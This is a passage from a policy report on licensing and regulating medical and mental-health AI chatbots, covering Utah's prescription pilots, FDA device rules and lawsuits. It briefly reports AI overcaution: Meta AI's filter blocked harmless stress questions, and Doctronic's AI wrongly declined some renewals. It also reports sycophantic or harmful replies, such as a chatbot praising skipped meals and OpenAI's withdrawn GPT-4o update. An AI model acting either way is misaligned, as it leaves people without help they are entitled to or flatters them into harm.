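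Most of these plans are still only proposals. The closest thing to a trial is in Utah, which lets a few companies use AI to renew prescriptions and, since autumn 2026, to issue some new ones.

### A licence modelled on a doctor's

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025), published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, proposed such a licence to address a weakness in current regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, but most do one narrow job, such as sorting lung lesions by risk. A large language model can do many jobs, and several companies may have helped build and adapt it, leaving nobody clearly answerable for the result.

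The proposed licence, as summarised by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, would follow the stages of a doctor's career. An AI system would first take national board examinations, with technical tests for each skill it is meant to have. It would then enter a "residency", a supervised pilot in a health system accredited for this work. If it did well, it would receive a licence setting its scope of practice and how independently it may act. For example, a licence might allow it to counsel adults with mild depression as long as a psychologist reads every conversation.

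A hospital that wanted to use the system would make a separate decision. Its AI committee would check how the system worked there, choose which licensed functions to allow, and monitor the results. If the results fell below a set threshold, the committee could withdraw one function or switch the system off, much as a hospital can limit what a surgeon does.

The system would retake updated tests once a year, and a digital licensing board would review data on its clinical performance and hear complaints. The board could put a system on probation, order the developer to patch it or add guardrails, or suspend or revoke its licence. A public database would let patients look up disciplined systems and the plans for correcting them.

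This covers the whole correction loop on paper, but it would rely on hospital committees to notice much of the harmful advice, and people who use a counselling app at home have no such committee. For those apps, the board would depend on its own tests or on complaints, which many users never make.

Bressman and colleagues would prefer a new federal board. Failing that, the FDA could assess systems before release, and state medical boards could handle later oversight and discipline. Assessment by the FDA would spare developers 50 separate state applications. The stated aim is that "innovation scales with accountability and not ahead of it". Pearson's *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional* reports that Bressman and colleagues saw an opening for a more agile approach because the federal government had signalled that it would regulate AI more lightly.

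### How liability would shift

Under this proposal, liability for harm depends on how independently the AI works. The supervising clinician and their institution are liable if the AI has a restricted licence or performs a high-risk function. The developer is liable for lower-risk functions that the AI performs more independently. For example, if a chatbot drafted a treatment plan for bipolar disorder and a psychiatrist approved it, the psychiatrist and the clinic would be liable for a mistake. The developer would be liable for a mistake the same chatbot made while teaching breathing exercises unsupervised.

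This makes sense where the clinician has a real chance to stop a bad reply. A psychiatrist who has to approve 200 plans a day has little chance to do so and cannot retrain the model. The rule could also encourage a developer to keep a nominal supervisor indefinitely, because the supervisor takes on the liability. A board could limit how many cases one clinician may supervise, or hold the developer responsible for faults that a careful clinician would have missed.

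### Two other designs

Alon Bergman, another Penn LDI researcher, published a plan with Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel in *JAMA* in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, he applied it to a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed the cases. The licence would cover particular tasks in that clinic, such as taking histories and recommending next steps, but not prescribing alone. It would expire after a year or two.

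Bergman wants AI to make up part of the country's shortage of doctors. He argues that software that helps existing doctors work faster cannot make up a shortfall of tens of thousands, so some systems will have to treat patients with little or no supervision. He proposes that Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, paid for by fees from developers. States would have to accept the office's judgment of a system's competence, but could still set rules on scope and supervision.

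The third design is *The AI Medical Services Act*, a model bill that any state legislature can adopt, written by the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale. The bill would license the company that operates an AI service and treat the company as a health-care provider. One class of licence covers therapy and coaching for people who already have a diagnosis, a referral or a self-identified condition. Every company would start with a provisional licence of up to two years and would need malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's.

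The bill is much more favourable to developers than the academic plans. A new state board would have 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if the research needed ethical review. If it missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a temporary licence after swearing that it met the minimum requirements. The bill would also cap damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, except in cases such as gross negligence. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act*, a summary of an almost identical bill, promises shorter waits and cheaper care, and presents licensing as an "Anti-California" strategy for attracting companies.

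| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence holder | AI system | AI system in a particular setting | Company that operates it |
| Test of competence | Exams for each skill | Median human score on medical exams | Safety benchmarks that match or exceed human care |
| Supervised period | Pilot at an accredited centre | Set number of reviewed cases | Up to two years on a provisional licence |
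| Later checks | Yearly retest and performance data | Monitoring, and renewal every one or two years | Yearly performance report |
| Regulator | Ideally a federal digital board | New federal office | New state board |

### Prescribing without a doctor

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs without a human's approval if the state had authorised this and the FDA had cleared the system. That would remove a federal obstacle, but states would still have to decide how to supervise an AI prescriber. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that in July 2026 state and federal law still did not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, and that Utah's trial depended on a waiver.

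The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist doctors rather than replace them. That position is hard to reconcile with Bergman's plan for systems that treat patients without a doctor. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, took a similar position on Utah's trial, urging the state's medical board to press for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight.

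### A worked example: harmful replies about eating

To see how discipline might work under a digital board, suppose a company runs a chatbot that counsels adults with anxiety and low mood. The board tested and licensed version 1 in January. By May the company is running version 3, and a woman complains that the chatbot praised her sister for skipping meals.

Investigators need to find out which version wrote the reply. The Cicero bill would require companies to keep a copy of every version for two years, including the model's weights and standing instructions, so that investigators can replay a conversation. Once they trace the reply to version 2, someone must decide whether that version was still the licensed chatbot. If it was, the company may have given substandard care. If it wasn't, every conversation since the update was unlicensed practice, even where the chatbot gave good advice.

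The board then runs 400 test conversations about food and weight on versions 2 and 3. Clinicians judge that version 2 gave a harmful reply in 12 percent of them and version 3 in 9 percent. Version 3 still has the fault, so the board can act on the current product. If version 3 had passed every test, the board would have had to decide whether to discipline the company over a version that nobody uses any more.

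Suspending the chatbot would cut off thousands of anxious users who never mention food, so the board instead imposes probation and orders the company to pass anyone who talks about restricting food to a human clinician. Engineers add a filter to do this, creating version 4. The board must then decide whether the existing licence covers this seemingly small change, because a crude filter might also turn away a diabetic asking about snacks or a depressed user who has lost their appetite. Testing takes time, and people keep using version 3 until the filter is ready.

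By August the company has retrained the model, and the new version 5 gives no harmful replies in the same 400 conversations. The board's hardest decision about identity is now whether version 5 can keep version 1's exam results. Retraining can change replies on any subject, as Google's Gemini update did during the Canadian audit. The board should therefore repeat all the exams, including those on anxiety, and use some conversations that the company has not seen.

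Version 5 also needs a second supervised period with real users. If clinicians read 300 conversations about eating and find nothing harmful, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such conversations are harmful. If one conversation in 100 concerns eating, the chatbot must hold about 30,000 conversations to produce those 300.

In November the board restores the full licence. A month later, the supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer one. The company that runs the chatbot has changed nothing, but its users are now talking to version 6, and someone must again decide whether this is the chatbot the board licensed.

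The Cicero bill ties a company's permitted work to the technical specifications and training data it gave the board, but has no rule on when an updated model needs new approval. A workable law would need such a rule, which might require repeating all the exams after any change to the model's weights, and running shorter tests after a change to its filters or instructions. But even a short instruction can change much of a chatbot's behavior, so the shorter tests would have to cover more than the problem the instruction was meant to fix.

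### The terms of Utah's trial

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, which can waive particular state rules for companies that want to test AI. The regulator of the profession concerned must agree to each waiver. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a waiver agreement does not license an AI company to practise a profession. The agreement does, however, contain most of the parts of a proposed AI licence, including a scope, a supervised period, regular reports and a regulator that can withdraw permission.

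The best-documented agreement is with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The chatbot asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine still works. It is not allowed to start a treatment, change one or renew a controlled substance. The list of about 190 permitted drugs includes psychiatric medicines and birth control but excludes injections and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore.

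Doctronic must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name. The company reports to the state each month, and it must either buy malpractice insurance that covers its AI or set aside its own money to cover claims.

In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. After doctors have reviewed 250 renewals in a group of drugs, and with the office's approval, the AI can send renewals for that group directly. The state originally required only 250 in total. The new threshold is better, but even if none of the 250 is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals in that group could still be as high as about 1.2 percent.

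It is not entirely clear how closely doctors will check the AI's prescriptions in the second phase. According to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a clinician will review prescriptions soon after the AI issues them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10 percent of cases. Both describe random sampling in the third phase.

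An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the state can extend it twice, by up to a year each time. Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026. The office can also end an agreement at any time for any reason, because a company has no property right in taking part. A Californian board, by contrast, needs clear and convincing evidence to discipline a psychologist, and may take three years. The Cicero bill would give AI companies similar protections, including a formal hearing and a chance to go to court. A full licence could therefore make a harmful chatbot harder to stop than under Utah's temporary arrangement.

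### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the programme immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, spot a new drug interaction or stop a medicine that no longer works.

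The state refused the next day, replying that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It also noted that the board was only advisory and complained that its members had acted outside a public meeting. An opinion piece about Bergman's plan in STAT News (2026) called the backlash "predictable, and avoidable". The state could have avoided it by showing the board the agreement before signing.

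Members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly questioned some of the drugs on Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. In response, the AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May proposed removing flecainide and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal. The office has since confirmed that the list no longer contains flecainide or butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines. This is one of the few documented cases in which outside clinicians raised a problem with a health AI system and a regulator got it changed.

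The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In the memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. It now says that companies in its programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The medical board has formed a working group that meets the office regularly and comments on new proposals, but it still has no veto.

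### Early results

Results from the first five months suggest that the AI mostly agreed with Doctronic's doctors. For every 100 requests, it recommended renewing about 72. The first doctor agreed with about 66 of these recommendations and wanted more information on the other roughly six. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases and agreed with the AI on all but about two. The AI declined to renew the remaining 28, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in about nine of them.

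The sample was small, and the company's own doctors reviewed it. The second opinion could only improve the score, because renewals that the first doctor had approved didn't get one. The doctors also judged each case on the information that the AI had collected, so if the AI failed to learn that a patient taking an antidepressant had since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, they could all agree on an unsafe renewal.

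A patient's full health record might reveal the new diagnosis. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain these records or offer a video appointment, but recommended only that the company encourage patients to accept one or the other. It argued that the list already excluded the drugs for which records mattered most, and that a requirement would shut out many of the roughly 22 percent of Utah adults without a regular doctor. Pharmacists and telehealth services also often renew prescriptions without full records. But the office acknowledged that missing information can matter most in long-term illness, which the programme is meant to serve.

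About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. It has since begun an independent review of the results. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more renewals, but a system that refuses less often would need to be checked again.

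### New prescriptions and mental health

A later agreement goes further by letting Nolla Health's app diagnose acne in adults and prescribe creams and other skin treatments, but not pills. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, check prescriptions afterwards for the next 500, and then review a sample. Doctors can stop approving each prescription in advance only if they have agreed with the AI at least 95 percent of the time and it has never missed a case that its rules required it to block. The AI can choose only from treatments the company has already approved.

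Pilots of this kind also require a company to report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours and immediately return to having a doctor review every case. This emergency rule is useful because it gives the state an option between taking no action and closing the service.

Utah has also authorised Legion Health to use AI for prescription renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce partly justifies this pilot by citing a shortage of mental health providers in most of the state's counties. An earlier agreement with ElizaChat concerned AI in mental health. The published prescription results don't show whether a counselling chatbot would be safe. A renewal has only a few possible outcomes and a doctor can check it in minutes, while a counselling session can go wrong gradually over dozens of replies.

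Utah's waivers also cover only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs federal approval. The Associated Press reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the prescription programme.

### Exam results and real conversations

Medical exams are a poor guide to how well an AI system will advise the public. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had more than 1,200 people work through medical scenarios. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that people using a chatbot chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than with a Google search. Chatbots given the full clinical details directly diagnosed 94 percent of the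 cases correctly.

One figure concerns the diagnosis and the other what the person decided to do, so the gap between them does not show exactly how much went wrong in the conversation. But people often left out symptoms, and the chatbots often failed to ask about them. Licensing exam questions include the relevant facts, so a system can pass without being good at getting them from a frightened patient.

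Bergman's exam requirement would exclude very few of today's leading models, because they can already beat the median human candidate. Passing is therefore a weak reason to grant a licence, but an exam can still expose a bad system and provide a good reason to refuse it a licence. For example, ArentFox Schiff describes a Mount Sinai study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6 percent of emergencies.

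Supporters of licensing can reply that their plans also include a supervised period with real patients. This answers the objection only if the supervisors read whole conversations and find out what patients did afterwards. If they check only the AI's final recommendation, they won't see which questions it failed to ask.

### Faster updates and slower boards

Developers can release several versions of a model in a year, so a yearly exam could easily test a system that is about to be replaced. Some updates would need a new residency for licensing to offer much protection, but requiring one for every update would make licensing unworkable.

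However, regulators can move faster than licensing boards usually do. Utah's AI office proposed new limits on Doctronic's drugs 16 days after the medical board's letter. Automated tests are also cheap (the Canadian audit cost $42), so a board could run thousands of conversations before each release and have clinicians review only the doubtful ones. Developers would have to accept a short delay before each update, which seems reasonable for a chatbot that counsels suicidal people, unless the update fixes a dangerous fault. In that case, the board could let the company return to the last approved version while the board tested the new one.

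### Suspending a service with millions of users

When a board suspends a therapist, perhaps 50 clients have to find someone else, but suspending a chatbot could leave two million people without their usual support overnight, some of them in crisis. A board might hesitate even when the evidence was strong, and a large company would have more bargaining power than a small one.

The Cicero bill requires each company to have a plan for closing down, and to transfer patients' data to another custodian within 72 hours. That would protect their records, but it would not help a patient who needs to talk during a panic attack. Utah's rule of returning to full human review is better for patients, and it works for prescriptions because there are relatively few and each takes little time to review. But if a counselling chatbot held 100,000 conversations a day and a clinician could review 100, the company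 would need 1,000 clinicians at short notice.

Boards therefore need narrower powers as well. They could stop a chatbot from discussing one subject, close it to new users, or order a return to an earlier version. Before receiving a licence, a company could also arrange for human crisis services to take over, and show that the arrangement works.

### Who would sit on the board

Existing boards know medicine or psychology but seldom know how developers train and test models. California's psychology board had already concluded that its staff needed training on AI. Utah had the opposite problem when an office that specialised in AI approved a medical programme without consulting the medical board. It now plans to have outside evaluators check both the clinical and the technical side of new proposals.

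A specialised board could combine both kinds of knowledge, but much would depend on who its members were. The Cicero bill's board would have 11 members, including one physician, one psychologist and four experts in fields such as AI, health technology or patient safety. Any rule that significantly restricted what AI services may do would need a two-thirds majority, or eight votes, so the four experts could block it even if everyone else supported it. The bill's supporters present this as protection against professions that want to keep out competitors. It would also let the AI industry block restrictions if a governor filled those four seats with its allies.

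### Chatbots without a licence

The licences might also miss the products people use most. Under the Cicero bill, companies need no licence for AI that gives general information, or for AI that only suggests what to do about a chronic or non-critical condition. A general-purpose chatbot that discussed someone's depression every night could be exempt, as long as it left the decisions to the user. Utah's agreements cover only the companies that sign them.

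A careful company could then pay for exams, insurance and supervision while an unlicensed competitor offered much the same conversations for free. To make a licence worth having, the Cicero Institute's bill would require many private insurers to pay for treatment by licensed AI when they would pay a human for the same service. That could attract companies that sell to patients and hospitals, but OpenAI does not need insurance payments to keep ChatGPT running.

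A state could apply more pressure by combining a licence with a ban like the one in Illinois, so that only chatbots that had passed the tests could offer therapy. Its definition of therapy would still have to cover general-purpose chatbots acting as counsellors, but not every conversation about a bad day.

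## Review of chatbots as medical devices

The licences in the previous section are mostly proposals, but the FDA already reviews medical devices before they go on sale and can order dangerous ones off the market. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and regulators call such software "software as a medical device". A therapy chatbot that went through the FDA's review would face legal duties at every step of the correction loop. No generative mental health chatbot has yet gone through this review, and the companies behind the most popular chatbots have never had to apply.

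### Intended use

The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that US law treats AI as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Classification therefore depends on the maker's purpose rather than on what the software can do or how most people use it.

A company's own claims are usually the best evidence of a product's purpose, though the FDA can also consider how the product works. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes that even low-risk software can fall under FDA oversight if its labelling, claims or functions refer to a disease or suggest clinical decision-making.

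Chatbot apps that give the same advice can face different FDA requirements because of how they are advertised. Suppose two companies build apps on the same language model. One advertises its app as a treatment for panic disorder, the other as a way to relax and manage stress. A user tells each app that they have had panic attacks on the train every morning for a month. Both apps teach the same breathing exercise and suggest facing the journey in small steps. The first company needs the FDA's permission to sell its app, and the second probably does not. A general-purpose chatbot could give the same reply even if its maker advertises no health benefit.

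### The wellness exemption

The second company benefits from what people loosely call the wellness exemption, which has two parts. In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce device rules against low-risk products that make only general wellness claims.

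FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) updated this policy in January 2026. Acceptable claims include promoting relaxation and managing stress, according to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how much the update changed. Foley's *Digital Health Policy* describes the update and guidance on clinical software issued the same day as relaxing the rules for wearables and other low-risk products. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* describes some extra flexibility but no wholesale revision.

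For therapy chatbots, Honigman's reading seems more accurate. A company could already sell a stress-management app without review under the 2019 policy, and it still cannot use the exemption to sell a treatment for depression. The guidance on clinical software is also of little help to companies selling consumer chatbots, because the legal exclusion behind it covers advice to health professionals, not to patients.

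### From risk class to recall

A company that wants to sell a chatbot for depression first has to establish the chatbot's risk class. Class I devices carry low risk, Class II moderate and Class III high. Most Class I devices can go on sale without review. For Class II, a company usually has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If there is no close equivalent, it can use the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices. Class III devices need full premarket approval, normally with clinical trials.

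Trials before sale can easily miss rare harms, so the company's duties continue afterwards. If the company learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, it must normally tell the FDA within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm. The FDA publishes many of these reports in a searchable database. Companies must report a case even if no journalist has heard about it, whereas the voluntary incident databases depend on press coverage.

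Someone still has to connect the harm to the device. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has delivered the wrong dose, but the user may be the only person who has read a chatbot's mistake. The maker of a therapy chatbot would therefore need to search for dangerous conversations itself, as well as waiting for complaints.

When a device proves dangerous, the company usually recalls it voluntarily. The FDA can order a recall if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. A software recall is often a patch. A company that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must generally report this to the FDA within ten working days, and the FDA can monitor whether the recall has worked. By contrast, when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it decided for itself what to disclose and how to check that the fix worked.

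Unlike the Cicero Institute's model licensing bill, device law also has a rule for updates. A company needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. To avoid applying each time, it can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the future changes and how the company will test them. Such a plan might let engineers retrain a filter that detects suicidal messages, as long as the filter still caught an agreed share of them.

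Changes that the supplier of the underlying model makes are harder to plan for. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the maker of the finished device would have to evaluate it. The FDA has asked for ideas on how device makers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates, perhaps through contracts or technical controls.

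### The 2025 advisory committee meeting

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that gives advice but cannot make rules, about generative AI devices for mental health. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by saying that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. These tools include the chatbots that most people in distress use.

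FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's discussion of a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depressive disorder who were not in therapy. Members saw benefits, including earlier access to therapy and help for rural patients, but worried that the chatbot might invent information or miss cues that a human therapist would notice. They wanted a clinician to examine each patient before prescribing the chatbot, partly because drug use or a metabolic illness can cause psychiatric symptoms. They also wanted the patient and clinician to agree in advance on what to do if the symptoms got worse.

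Members wanted trials to measure improvements in symptoms and also to count false negatives, such as suicidal messages that the chatbot missed. They doubted that a waiting list was an ideal comparison group. People on a waiting list receive nothing, so such a trial cannot show whether patients improve because of the chatbot's therapy or because any attention helps them.

Researchers at Dartmouth College published the best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot, their own Therabot, in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The trial included 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 used Therabot and 104 were put on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group over four weeks. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be at risk or Therabot replied inappropriately. The results are encouraging for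 supervised use, but they provide little evidence of how safe Therabot would be without supervision.

The FDA then asked about a version that people could buy without a prescription, and one that would diagnose and treat depression without a clinician. The committee was more comfortable with this for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. Members said it may be important for trials to show that the autonomous version performs as well as one that involves a human. They also wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period.

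For patients aged 21 and under, members called for large trials, advice from child psychiatrists and a design specific to each age group. They also wanted a clear distinction between wellness products and medical care, so that products would not gradually take on medical work that nobody had reviewed.

### The FDA's position in 2026

The FDA's next major step was a discussion paper in August 2026. The agency says on the paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Covington points out that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance followed years later.

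The paper proposes judging risk by what the software does and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong answer. A chatbot that explains what insomnia is would pose little risk on either measure, while one that told a person with bipolar disorder to change their lithium dose would pose a high risk on both. But Covington notes that the paper does not settle which functions make a product a device, or how the new risk levels correspond to Classes I to III.

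The FDA also suggests a "competency-based assessment", inspired by the exams, supervision and public reporting that doctors face, according to MedTech Dive. The agency reasons that a generative model has too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. Such an assessment would bring device review closer to the proposed AI licences. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

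The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Health-care providers argued that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two measures of risk but asks the FDA not to apply the word "device" to software outside the existing legal definition (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

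In September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI devices. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page from the maker of a mental health app, reports that none of the 1,614 AI authorisations on the FDA's list that month was for a generative product for a mental health condition. The nearest exception may be UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025 and which includes a voice agent, but according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, the AI voice has only a limited role. In July 2026 the FDA cleared Motivista, an app for certain symptoms of schizophrenia, but Moen notes that it is not conversational AI.

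The device centre also plans guidance on the clinical evidence for digital mental health devices. Until the rules are clearer, many companies will probably keep their products outside FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI health tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

### Woebot, Limbic and ChatGPT

Woebot Health's chatbot taught skills from cognitive behavioural therapy using replies that staff had written in advance. The company tried to enter the regulated market, but gave up and closed the app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told STAT News that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and that AI was moving faster than the regulator. Her account is one-sided, but it illustrates a real disadvantage for companies that openly say they treat illness.

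Limbic has found an easier way to enter the market. Its service, Unpacked, uses an AI voice to deliver 20-minute therapy sessions by telephone to people with depression or anxiety. In August 2026 it joined TEMPO, an FDA pilot linked to a Medicare payment programme. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency may agree not to enforce certain rules for participants, including the requirement for authorisation before sale. The exemption applies only within the Medicare programme. The device must not pose a potentially serious risk to patients, a clinician must supervise the treatment, and the FDA expects the company to apply for authorisation eventually.

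Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that clinicians review Unpacked's sessions and each patient's progress, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over. Limbic gave the FDA more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies. The agency asks candidates for a plan to report side effects and new risks periodically, perhaps every six months. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* adds that patients must give enhanced consent.

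The pilot could show how an AI therapist performs with real patients under supervision. The results will depend heavily on the supervisors' workload, because Limbic hopes to treat far more people than its clinicians could treat alone. The FDA should publish how many sessions each clinician oversees and how often clinicians step in. Without those figures, it would be hard to tell whether a good result came from a safe chatbot or from clinicians stepping in often.

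OpenAI has not had to meet these requirements for ChatGPT, although a user can discuss depression with it every night. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. No device regulator required OpenAI to work with clinicians or add crisis features. ChatGPT has a billion users and no clinician taking part in its conversations, yet only the closely supervised service has to satisfy the FDA.

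### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Under its 2025 guidance on digital mental health tools, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, also looks first at the maker's stated purpose, then at how sophisticated the software is. Medical device law would not normally cover a digital leaflet about anxiety, but it could cover a chatbot that tailored treatment to a diagnosed patient. Makers can largely certify their own products in the lowest class, but an independent body must assess those in Class IIa and above. Limbic was the first mental health AI product certified as Class IIa in the UK, according to Fierce Healthcare.

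The National Health Service (NHS) provides another check because it can decide what to buy. In 2023 NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments, recommended several digital therapies for depression and anxiety while their makers gathered more evidence. A clinician was to assess each patient first. This protects NHS patients but not people who download a companion app themselves.

EU law defines a device's purpose by what its maker states in the label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in Class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent body must then assess it, and the maker must report serious incidents after release. But the regulation expressly excludes general-purpose software, even in a health-care setting, and software for lifestyle and well-being.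 A chatbot company can therefore avoid device review in Europe much as it can in the United States.

### Moving the boundary

Some patient advocates want regulators to consider how people actually use a chatbot. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the FDA's advisory committee about a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health.

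The case for this change is strong when a company knows that people use its product this way. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning and has trained its models to respond to them, so it cannot plausibly regard therapy-like conversations as a rare misuse of its product. Bad advice about lithium is also just as dangerous to a patient whether the app is advertised for bipolar disorder or for homework.

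An article in Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, opposes treating mental health chatbots as medical devices. It argues that their advice involves no clinical relationship or personalised diagnosis, and that companies are already raising their own standards. The first claim is doubtful, because some chatbots have assessed a user's symptoms and suggested a diagnosis when asked. The improved test results for newer models give some support to the second.

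A more serious objection is that a test based on use would classify every general-purpose chatbot as a medical device. People ask ChatGPT about depression, diabetes and back pain, so OpenAI might need clinical evidence for hundreds of conditions and new clearance for each major update. The FDA could not easily review all of this. Companies might respond by blocking all health questions, which would most hurt people with no other source of advice. In the Canadian audit, Meta AI's filter blocked harmless questions about stress.

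A numerical threshold would not solve the problem by itself. If the law covered any chatbot that a million people a week used for mental health, ChatGPT would qualify even if only one user in 1,000 did so. A companion app with 200,000 users would not be covered, even if all of them relied on it as a therapist. If the law instead covered products where at least half the users sought mental health support, it would include the companion app but probably not ChatGPT.

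A better compromise would separate duties after release from review before sale. Makers of widely used general-purpose chatbots would not need a clinical trial for every condition, but they would have to report deaths and serious injuries linked to health conversations, correct dangerous faults and show a regulator that the corrections had worked. Products sold as treatment would still need full review. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether stronger monitoring could make up for greater uncertainty before sale, but only for products that are already devices. Congress would probably have to extend the reporting and correction duties to other chatbots.

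If the duty applied only to companies that knew about dangerous conversations, some might stop looking for them. Congress could instead require large chatbot companies to regularly measure how much people use their chatbots for health questions, and to let an independent auditor check the method on a protected sample of conversations.

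## Lawsuits and consumer-protection enforcement

Most chatbot companies have avoided device review, but anyone who believes a chatbot injured them can sue without a regulator's permission. A court can then force the company to hand over records that no outside auditor has seen. The law firm ArentFox Schiff counted more than 24 suits against chatbot developers in the 18 months to mid-2026. Public officials have also brought cases, mostly under laws against misleading consumers.

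None of the private suits described here had reached a verdict by early December 2026, so the plaintiffs' accounts of what a chatbot told them remain allegations.

### How a lawsuit can change a chatbot

A court that finds a company liable usually orders it to pay damages. Compensatory damages cover the injured person's losses, and punitive damages punish especially bad conduct. A company that expects to pay damages may find it cheaper to fix the chatbot, but the award itself does not require it to.

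A judge can issue an injunction ordering a company to add a warning, withdraw a feature or submit to an audit, and can penalise the company if it disobeys. The judge will usually need outside experts to check compliance, since a court has no staff who test chatbots.

Most civil suits settle before trial. A settlement can include product changes and a way to check them, but many settlements are confidential, so other users cannot tell whether the company promised to correct the fault or only paid the plaintiffs.

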